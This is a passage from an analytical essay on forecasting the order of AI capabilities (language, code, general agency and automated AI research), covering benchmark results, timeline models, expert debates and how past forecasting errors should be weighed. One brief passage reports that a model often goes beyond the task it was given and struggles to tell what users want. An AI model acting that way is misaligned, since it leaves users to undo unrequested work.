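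The newer results are from tests of office work, and most come from the developers themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task. On a legal test that gives no marks to work with an invented citation or a similar error, Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable. These comparisons show fast progress and falling costs, but not how close either model is to a competent lawyer or analyst.

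One of the results does give some indication of reliability. In a test that requires finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it got the other 37.5% wrong at least once. Its average on a single attempt could have been as high as 92.5%, if it missed each of those questions only once. An employer might be happy with an analyst who is right nine times in ten, but would want to know in advance which questions the analyst was likely to get wrong.

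OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the best results of any model for operating computers and browsers. Agents had already matched the human score on OSWorld in 2025, but that benchmark's tasks take people only a few minutes each.

Even the best models were poor at working out what users wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted, and that it often goes beyond the task. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with. This weakness matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a user can ignore a misguided answer but may have to undo a week of an agent's work. It also fits Epoch AI's finding that no model did the work of Epoch's staff to the standard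 Epoch expects of an employee.

### The answer under two definitions

Under a weak definition of agentic general intelligence, an agent qualifies if it can take on most kinds of computer work without separate training for each, and often succeeds at tasks that take a person an hour or more. The strong definition, used so far, requires the agent to match a capable person in most fields. The dates below are rough because no single test corresponds to any of these milestones.

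| Milestone | When AI reached it | Time since language competence |
|---|---|---|
| Language competence | Late 2022 or early 2023 | – |
| Code competence | Late 2024 or 2025 | About two years |
| General agency, weak definition | 2025 or 2026 | Two to four years |
| General agency, strong definition | Not by December 2026 | At least three and a half years |

Language came before general agency under either definition. The agents of 2023 could converse fluently but failed at most of what people asked them to do, so it would be hard to date general agency early enough to reverse the order.

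It is less certain that code came before general agency. It clearly did under the strong definition, but under the weak one the two arrived close together, and their order depends on where the threshold is set. This is partly because repairing real software is itself work for an agent, so AI could hardly have become competent at code without acquiring much of what a general agent needs. If writing short programs counts as competence at code, that competence dates to 2021, well before general agency.

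The strong definition also doesn't settle what "most fields" includes. If it includes nursing and plumbing, general agency can't arrive before robots that can do those jobs, and a forecaster could have predicted its place in the order from that alone. But even for work that people do entirely on a computer, the evidence in late 2026 did not show that agents met the definition. They could do many hours of programming, as measured by METR's time horizons, but there was no good evidence that they could run a project for months in an unfamiliar field.

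### Whether language and agency are one capability

Language and agency might not be separate capabilities. The same model provides both. Every action an agent takes begins as text, and a model that interprets instructions, error messages and web pages better will also act better. On this view, a chatbot is already a weak agent, and it becomes a good one as its language model gets stronger. Language would then have come before general agency only in the sense that a runner can run one mile before ten, and forecasting that order correctly would not be impressive.

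The effects of memory give some support to this. After OpenAI changed two settings, Sol solved levels it had previously failed, without further training. The model must already have had the ability, and a poor harness had hidden it. Some of the failures of 2023 may have had the same cause.

But a system can be good at language or agency without being good at both. AlphaStar could manage a StarCraft army but could not read a sentence. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were excellent at language but made almost no progress in a wordless game that ordinary people solve. If language and agency were the same ability at different levels, models that good at language should have done at least moderately well. A language model seems to provide most of what a general agent needs, and memory and training on whole tasks provide the rest. A forecaster who saw this in 2020 could have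 predicted the order with some confidence, but would have had to guess whether the remaining parts would take two years or twenty.

Silver and colleagues see language as growing out of agency. They treat speaking as a kind of action, which people learn because it helps them get what they want. If "language" means being able to negotiate a deal or build a relationship over several years, then it requires agency, and AI did not have it before agency. The milestone of language competence is less demanding, and a model can reach it without wanting or planning anything.

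### Learning on the job

Some critics think that present agents lack something essential and shouldn't be called general even in the weak sense. Their best candidate for what is missing is the ability to learn on the job. A new bookkeeper is slow in the first week but much better by the sixth month, having learned which suppliers send bad invoices and which manager dislikes phone calls. A language model's connections normally stay fixed once training ends, so an agent that has kept a company's books for six months has the same underlying skills as on its first day, plus any notes it has made.

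*Reward is enough* gives a reason to take this seriously. It argues that a rich environment contains far more potentially useful knowledge than any agent can store in advance, so an agent has to learn from its own circumstances. It adds that training on existing data will at best solve problems that people have already largely solved. Training with rewards partly overcomes these limits, but it happens in the developer's data centre rather than in the bookkeeper's office.

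ARC-AGI-3 is evidence on the other side, because winning its games requires learning during play. Astra invented a shorthand to record each game's rules and state. When ARC Prize let it write and run programs, it started one maze game with a program to find routes, then added one to fight guards and another to predict patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Its connections did not change, yet it learned the games in fewer moves than most people need. Developers could practise on the benchmark's public games, which may have helped, but the scores come from games they had not seen.

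So agents can learn within a single task, at least when the rules are fixed and the lessons fit into notes. It is much less clear whether notes are enough for a job. A bookkeeper can write down that a supplier rounds up its prices, but may not be able to explain why a particular invoice looks suspicious. An agent with six months of notes also has to find the right one when it needs it. A direct test would be to give agents and new hires the same unfamiliar job for six months and compare how much each improved. If the agents' work were no better in the last month than in the first, the critics would be right that something important is missing, and general agency would be further behind language and code than the weak definition suggests.

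## Forecasts of what follows automated coding

Forecasters who disagree about when AI will outdo people at everything often agree that it will take over programming first, then AI research, and then other intellectual work. Some expect this sequence to take a year or two, and others more than a decade.

### The AI Futures Project's sequence

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts three main steps. The first is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers may still be useful at that point.

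The second step is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do AI research without people. This requires research taste, which is the judgement to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The last step is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Suppose a company has 100 ideas for making its models learn from less text. An Automated Coder can program all 100 experiments, but the company has enough chips to run only ten. Progress then depends on picking the most useful ten. Once AI picks experiments better than the best researchers do, no part of the work has to wait for a person. The project expects research to then speed up so much that AI soon overtakes experts in other fields too.

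Most of this order follows from the definitions. AI research involves a lot of coding, and "virtually all cognitive tasks" includes AI research, so the last step can hardly come before the second. The forecast is much more informative about the time between steps, which could be months or decades.

### Dating the Automated Coder

The project used to forecast when the first step would happen by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

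In August 2026 the project adopted a method it prefers, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A speed-up of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the project subtracts 1 to get AI's contribution, and assumes that this contribution grows exponentially:

S(t) − 1 = (S₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here S₀ is the speed-up now, S(t) is the speed-up after t months, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2x in August, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20x for an Automated Coder. AI's contribution (the speed-up minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. The speed-up would be 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after 15 and 17x after 20.

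The result depends heavily on the inputs, and the present speed-up is uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4x on average.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 |
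| Speed-up now 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Speed-up now 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 |
| Speed-up now 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 |

The doubling time also comes largely from staff surveys. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x, so AI's contribution had doubled about every two months. The project adjusted this to 3.5 months because one of the models was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. Staff probably exaggerate, but this would not change the doubling time if they always exaggerated AI's contribution by the same factor.

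As a separate check, the project compared events with its *AI 2027* scenario and found them moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Events fitted the scenario's account of early 2026, when coding becomes automated, but not its account of mid-2026, when the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together.

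### How far the dates have moved

The project's forecast dates have moved later and then earlier, by more than a year each time. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, treated 2027 as the most likely year for automated coding. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo said "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The AI Futures Project then moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

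The largest change came in November 2026. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the project's forecasters, who now all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. People still controlled the process. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that the scores come from well-specified tests and that Anthropic redacted the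 most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

Some of METR's findings suggest a longer gap between coding and the later steps. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. The staff may have been wrong. But if the true figure was even half their estimate, most of the productivity gain did not lead to faster progress, and something else, such as chips or judgement, must have been holding research back.

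### Measuring research judgement

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best measurement of that judgement. It separates judgement from coding by dividing each project between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets the results but never writes the code. A second agent, the Coder, which is always the same model, runs the experiments. Human experts worked with the same Coder, so they and the tested models had equally good programming help.

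The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that models can't train on them. In one example task, which they designed but did not use, the Researcher has about five billion tokens (words and parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and has to pick the 500 million that will best train a small language model. Some of the text is spam or menus, and there is a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu, although the two languages count equally in the score.

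Each researcher had 40 hours on one H100 chip. The score is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and a model reached it in 20, the model scores 2x. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the human standard. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15x to 4.37x. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

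The multiplier of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. Another of their measures, the quality of the models' final results regardless of time taken, is a reason for caution because it doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no clear acceleration. Models were reaching the experts' level much sooner but improving far more slowly beyond it.

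The tasks are also easier than real research in important ways. A Researcher can find out in minutes how good its latest attempt is. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

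Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions, or in the experts' submissions. Experts and the better models mostly combined published methods. So the tasks may not need much originality, and the benchmark can't show whether models have it.

TasteVal also does not measure how well a model chooses which problem to work on. This is hard to test because people disagree about the right choice. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's preferred choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

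Agents did much worse when they had to manage a whole project. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the rejected papers mentioned earlier. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions from two unpublished papers. They proposed some directions that impressed the experts, but soon dropped them because of poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and spent less than half of their budget for AI use. Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. But the agents failed at deciding when to persist and when to change course, which is a large part of research judgement.

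TasteVal also suggests that the second and third steps may begin before the first is complete. In August, early results showed a model matching experts at designing experiments, while the AI Futures Project still expected the Automated Coder to be some way off. One of the project's forecasters took this as a sign that the Automated Coder must be closer than they had thought. It could equally mean that some kinds of research judgement are easier for AI than the last and hardest parts of software engineering.

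### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence would take at least most of a decade to arrive. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

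The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either, and that AI research needs these abilities even less. An AI company will use a training method that works even if nobody understands why, whereas mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

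Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design on which modern language models are built. Researchers already knew its key ingredient, and an AI researcher Patel spoke to thinks people could have invented the transformer two years sooner. An automated system that tried many combinations of known ideas might have found it. If so, the lack of new ideas in TasteVal matters less than it seems.

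AI that is good only at AI research would still be far from good at everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) admits that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit his videos. But he expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which is far better at nearly every task. He thinks this progress would be broad because better ways of learning usually help with many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and then found that it could also write and draw.

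Cindy Wu, a critic, objected that most of the work of building general AI is deciding what to measure. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Results from 2026 partly support Wu. The best models became very good at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, a measure of general learning, within months, but they still could not do the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff well enough.

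### Erdil's case for a long gap

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, also expects AI to be good at research early, because the evolutionary argument implies that abstract reasoning is among the first capabilities AI acquires. Yet his median forecast for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), which reports a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

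Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can improve itself very far through better software alone. In the scenario they disagree about, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI uses them more efficiently to build still better AI, and this repeats until ten years of progress fit into about six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, because he thinks the evidence for it is too weak. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

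The evidence would have to be very good, because the forecast depends heavily on whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose that AI research becomes fully automated and that the next doubling of AI's abilities takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 20% more time, because the easy discoveries have been made, ten doublings take 26 years. Choosing between these forecasts requires knowing whether AI's growing abilities speed up research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down, and nobody has yet observed a fully automated laboratory.

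A small amount of remaining human work could also stop the loop, so the last tasks to be automated may matter more than the first. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of AI research and found that progress could sustain itself under most plausible assumptions if AI did everything. If a third of research spending still went on people, progress could sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

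Naam adds evidence from real work inside OpenAI, where the length of task that AI could complete at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. If that continues, AI will take much longer to learn a whole job than its benchmark scores suggest.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their dates of 2040 and 2027 suggest, because those dates refer to different milestones. AI could outperform every human expert at desk work years before it automated all work. When both are asked for the probability that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil says around 20% and Kokotajlo says more than 50%.

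### Katja Grace's question

In 2014 Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, wrote about work that takes a lot of thought but that hardly anyone had tried to automate, such as developing theories, winning political struggles and starting companies. She suggested that AI might be unable to do such work because it lacked skills that people use without thinking, such as sight and common sense. She asked whether, once AI had those skills, the rest of the work would be as easy to automate as chess or as hard as sight. A reader, Sebastian Hagen, replied that nobody had automated mathematics, programming or debugging either, although they resemble research and need little contact with the outside world.

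The question raised by Hagen's examples now has a fairly clear answer. AI was debugging real software and had solved famous problems in mathematics within about four years of the first chatbot that could converse on most subjects. It did so before it had some of the visual skills that Grace thought might have to come first, since leading models still failed to count tangled loops in a picture.

In AI research, models can design experiments well when someone else has chosen the problem and the score, but they cannot yet do so when they have to run the whole project. Even this is much more progress than the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected, since they predicted that their own job would not be automated for 50 years. The question is still open for Grace's other examples. Success in mathematics is weak evidence of how soon AI will be good at politics, because nobody can run a political struggle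 10,000 times to see which strategy wins.

### Choosing the order

Forethought thinks that people may be able to change the order of AI's effects, rather than only wait for them. It considers understanding the early effects at least as useful as knowing the dates. Its essay is about AI's effects on the world, which depend on what people pay for and adopt as well as on what AI can do. If rapid self-improvement seems likely to begin before the world is prepared, funders could first speed up tools that help governments and companies coordinate, or that automate safety research.

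Forethought argues against preparing only for superintelligence, which some people favor because they think it matters most. Technology rarely advances in one great jump, it says, so weaker systems will probably change a good deal first. It adds that people today have an advantage in working on the early changes, because only people alive before the first change can prepare for it. Later researchers can work on the later changes with help from better AI.

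The argument is stronger for effects than for capabilities. A single language model can write code, design experiments and summarise a treaty, so a funder can't easily advance one of these skills without the others. But a funder can pay for a treaty-negotiation tool that no company would otherwise build. How much time funders have depends on who is right about the gaps. If AI research is automated in 2027, most such tools will arrive too late to help, whereas Erdil's dates leave years to build them.

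AI companies have more direct control. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for all leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it.

### What to watch for by the end of 2028

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ most clearly on whether AI will beat every expert before 2029, but even that outcome would not prove either of them right. Suppose someone trusts them equally at the start, and takes Kokotajlo's probability for this event as 60% and Erdil's as 20%. That person should become 75% confident in Kokotajlo's view if it happens, and 67% confident in Erdil's if it doesn't. Several smaller observations would help more than waiting for this event.

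| Observation | Favours a short gap | Favours a long gap |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of programmers, measured by experiment | About 5x by June 2027 and 17x by April 2028 | Still below 3x in 2028 |
| Best TasteVal multiplier a year after Opus 5.5 | About 37x (doubling every 3 months) | About 4x (doubling every 14 months) |
| Final results on TasteVal | Start to improve much faster | Keep doubling about every 15 months |
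| Agents running whole research projects | Experts accept the papers | Experts still reject them for poor judgement |
| Pace of progress at AI companies | Keeps rising without faster growth in computing power | Stays near twice the old rate, or falls |
| Work unlike coding, such as video editing | Improves soon after AI research speeds up | Improves only after companies train for it separately |

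The last row is the most direct test of Patel's argument that better AI research will soon improve everything else. If AI becomes excellent at AI research in 2027 but still edits video poorly in late 2028, coding and research will have turned out to be special cases.

According to Patel, Erdil also predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo's forecast allows for both abilities, so they would support Erdil's view over Kokotajlo's only if they arrived while people were still running AI research. If neither arrived on time, progress would be slower than even Erdil expects.

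A deliberate slowdown would undermine most of these tests. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. If governments or companies slow development in 2027, a missed date will show very little about whether research would have followed coding closely.

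## How far past misjudgements should lower confidence

Experts have been badly wrong about chess, language and mathematics. A sceptic may infer that they are probably wrong about today's tasks too, so their forecasts of the order in which AI will acquire capabilities deserve little trust. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reports a version of this argument from an international panel. The panel observed that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026, and concluded that the next five years should surprise us just as much if the pace continues. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists past surprises to support a similar conclusion. For example, forecasters in 2021 expected the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it rose to 67.5%.

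These errors show that expertise does not guarantee good judgement. But how much they should lower confidence also depends on how often experts were right, which a list of surprises leaves out.

### Remembered errors are a selected sample

People remember forecasts that failed in an interesting way. Suppose experts make 100 forecasts and get 80 right. If people remember half of the 20 mistakes but only 5% of the 80 successes, they remember ten mistakes and four successes. The experts then seem to be wrong 71% of the time, when their true error rate is 20%.

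Choosing forecasts by how much attention they attracted has a similar effect. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. Bold claims attract attention, so this sample probably makes forecasters look worse than they are. All five were about whether something would happen by a deadline, so they are not evidence about order. Levermore scored all 32 milestones from one survey, so those results are a much better guide.

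Retelling can also make past errors seem worse than they were. In a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources. He found that AI researchers were very optimistic between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate the best-known examples.

In 1960, Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was badly wrong about the date, but in the same passage he predicted which work people would keep longest, including manual work in rough surroundings and services that depend on meeting face to face. That is partly a forecast of order, and the part about manual work has held up well.

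A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The article also claimed that a robot called Shakey could travel around the moon for months without instructions, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Other experts were much more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. People seldom retell Claude Shannon's 1961 forecast, perhaps because it was sensible. Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that long calculations were easy for computers but that pattern recognition and judgement were unusually hard. He suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine whose functions were spread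 over many components, which is roughly how neural networks work.

### Why good forecasters were wrong

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) warn against judging old forecasts by what we know now. They examined five famous cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. Its organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in a summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They had grounds for thinking so, though the forecast now looks foolish. They included some of the best-qualified people in the world, they had divided the problem into sensible parts, and computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do. Nobody had good reason to think that understanding English would be much harder than those calculations.

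The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no expertise in AI, and his 1965 attack on the field compared it to alchemy. But he correctly predicted that early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, and that ambiguity and context would make language hard for computers. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, by any reasonable standard available at the time, the Dartmouth proposal should have been more reliable than Dreyfus. This makes it hard to blame the old mistakes on carelessness and assume that today's experts would avoid them.

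Armstrong and colleagues also analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' dates varied almost as much as other people's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a similar collection and found that about 70% came from three groups, probably because those forecasts were easy to collect. In any case, a wide spread of dates for one milestone is no evidence about which of two milestones will come first.

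Even the direction of past errors is an unreliable guide. Forecasters in the 1960s expected progress too soon, while recent forecasters have mostly expected it too late. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI researchers and forecasters with excellent records on world politics had all underestimated it. Correcting these forecasts for the optimism of the 1960s would have made them less accurate.

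### When an order is easier to predict than a date

A forecaster can be very unsure when two milestones will arrive and still be fairly sure which will come first. If both arrival dates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the chance that A comes before B is:

P(A before B) = Φ((μB − μA) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB))

- μA and μB are the median forecast dates for A and B.
- σA and σB are their standard deviations, which measure how uncertain each date is.
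- ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated, and close to 1 if A and B nearly always arrive early or late together.
- Φ converts the result into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, and Φ(1) is about 84%.

The top of the fraction is the expected gap between the dates, and the bottom is the uncertainty about that gap. Suppose the median dates are 2030 for A and 2034 for B, and both standard deviations are five years. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty about the gap is √50, or about 7.1 years. Dividing 4 by 7.1 gives 0.57, so A has a 71% chance of coming first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty falls to √10, or about 3.2 years, and the chance rises to 90%. Each date is equally uncertain in both cases, with about a one in three chance of being wrong by more than five years.

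| Gap between medians | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 62% |
| 4 years | 71% | 90% |
| 8 years | 87% | 99% |

Real uncertainty is rarely so symmetrical, because a hard task may take decades longer than expected but cannot be achieved before today. The formula still shows which errors matter. If the price of computing falls faster than expected, both milestones probably arrive early and in the same order. If A turns out to be much harder than expected, only A is late, and B may come first.

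An error about funding doesn't affect the order only when funding changes across the whole field. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no immediate prospect of machines translating general scientific text, and the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. A forecaster who had not expected the cut would have been wrong about translation in particular. If companies move money from one task to another, the errors for the two tasks can even be negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance in the example falls to 68%.

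### How much error do forecasts share?

Forecasters seldom publish a correlation, but we can estimate it roughly from changes in their forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts made in 2022 and 2023 for the same 32 tasks. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, with a standard deviation of two years across tasks, and 11 moved later. If we treat the one-year average as the shared part and the two years as the part specific to each task, the correlation is about 1² / (1² + 2²), or 0.2. With that correlation, the chance in the example is only 74%.

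This estimate could easily be too low. Different people answered each year, so some of the variation between tasks is noise. A general speed-up would also move distant milestones by more years than near ones, which this calculation wrongly counts as a difference between tasks. The calculation also measures changes of opinion, which are not the same as errors.

Other evidence suggests a higher correlation, at least among tasks that language models do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on its mathematics and computer-use benchmarks largely rise and fall with scores on coding and machine learning, perhaps because one underlying ability affects them all. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI on all four measures of its abilities. They overestimated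 progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

### Which mistakes changed the order

The table sorts some well-known misjudgements by what the forecasters got wrong.

| Forecast | Main error | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Machines able to do any work by 1980 (Simon) | Overall pace | Little |
| Progress in 2025 according to *AI 2027* | Overall pace | Little |
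| Chess requires general intelligence | Difficulty of chess | Chess came decades earlier than general intelligence |
| All-purpose robots by 2010 (Moravec) | Difficulty of perception and movement | Conversation came first |
| A machine as intelligent as a lizard, then a baby, then Newton (Good) | Difficulty of animal skills | Advanced mathematics came before a child's dexterity |
| AI solves a famous mathematics problem in about 2054 | Difficulty of mathematics | Mathematics came before housework |

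*AI 2027* is a clear example of a forecast that got the pace wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events, and by July they estimated that measured progress was running at about 75% of the predicted speed. If that rate applied to everything, an event expected after 12 months would come after 16, and one expected after 24 would come after 32, so the order would be right even though every date was wrong. In practice the pace differed between measures, so some neighbouring events could still happen in a different order than predicted.

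The statistician I. J. Good misjudged both how fast AI would progress and which steps would be hard. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over scientific research by about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for a machine cleverer than any person to about 1994. He also thought that the main problem was to build a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from a baby's intelligence to Newton's would then take only a little more work. Choosing a later date would not have corrected that error about difficulty.

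Todd found that AI had reached almost every benchmark score sooner than forecasters expected. It reached one milestone, a time horizon of three hours at 80% success, about eight months early. But AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, which it did in 2026. A general speed-up cannot explain an error of 28 years when other forecasts were wrong by months or a few years, so the researchers must also have misjudged mathematics in particular.

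The table, too, is a selection of memorable mistakes, so it can't show how common each kind of error is. Errors about difficulty make better stories, so they are probably overrepresented.

Some apparent errors come from the wording of a question. Answers about tasks and answers about jobs conflicted in 2016 and still did in December 2024, when researchers gave 2042 as the date for AI to do every task and 2098 for every occupation, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Asking people directly which of two milestones will come first is safer.

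### Adjusting a stated probability

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that A will come before B, but similar forecasts have been right only 65% of the time, as in the 2016 survey when Levermore scored it. One way to combine the two figures is to average their log-odds. The odds are 9 to 1 for 90% and about 1.86 to 1 for 65%:

(ln 9 + ln 1.86) / 2 = (2.20 + 0.62) / 2 = 1.41

Converting back gives odds of e^1.41, about 4.1 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The past record therefore lowers the forecaster's confidence, but the predicted order is still more likely than the opposite one.

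Giving the general record and the forecast equal weight is a judgement that the record is exactly as informative as everything the forecaster knows about A and B. The forecast deserves more weight if the forecaster has a specific reason for it, such as that B uses A as a component, and less if it rests on a hunch. A forecaster who has already allowed for past mistakes should not correct for them again.

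The past success rate is also uncertain, and could have been anywhere from 47% to 79% by December 2026, depending on which milestones AI had reached. The table shows how a stated confidence of 90% would change.

| Past success rate | Forecast gets a quarter of the weight | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 61% | 74% | 83% |
| 65% | 73% | 80% | 86% |
| 79% | 82% | 85% | 88% |

The 65% comes from 162 pairs of milestones, but this is less evidence than the number suggests, because only ten milestones had been reached and each appears in many pairs. Six of the ten had the same median forecast of ten years, so their forecasts were right or wrong when compared with the same other milestones. Five of the ten involved producing text or code, and progress in language models helps to explain why they came early. Without those five, the researchers would have been right about 78% of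 the untied pairs. Misjudging one technology can therefore change the result by 13 percentage points, though 78% shouldn't be taken as the true figure, because it leaves out the subject the researchers forecast worst.

Who grades the predictions can matter even more. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers check the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009. The volunteers judged them true or weakly true 42% of the time, whereas one assessment commissioned by Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

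A better adjustment would use many past forecasts of the order in which capabilities would arrive, each with a probability, and check how often those given 90% were right. No such record exists for general AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts cannot have a track record on an event that has not happened. Accuracy on short-term questions is a poor substitute, because in the 2022 tournament it was almost uncorrelated with people's views about long-term risks and so could not show whose long-term views to trust.

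### Next steps, long sequences and claims of impossibility

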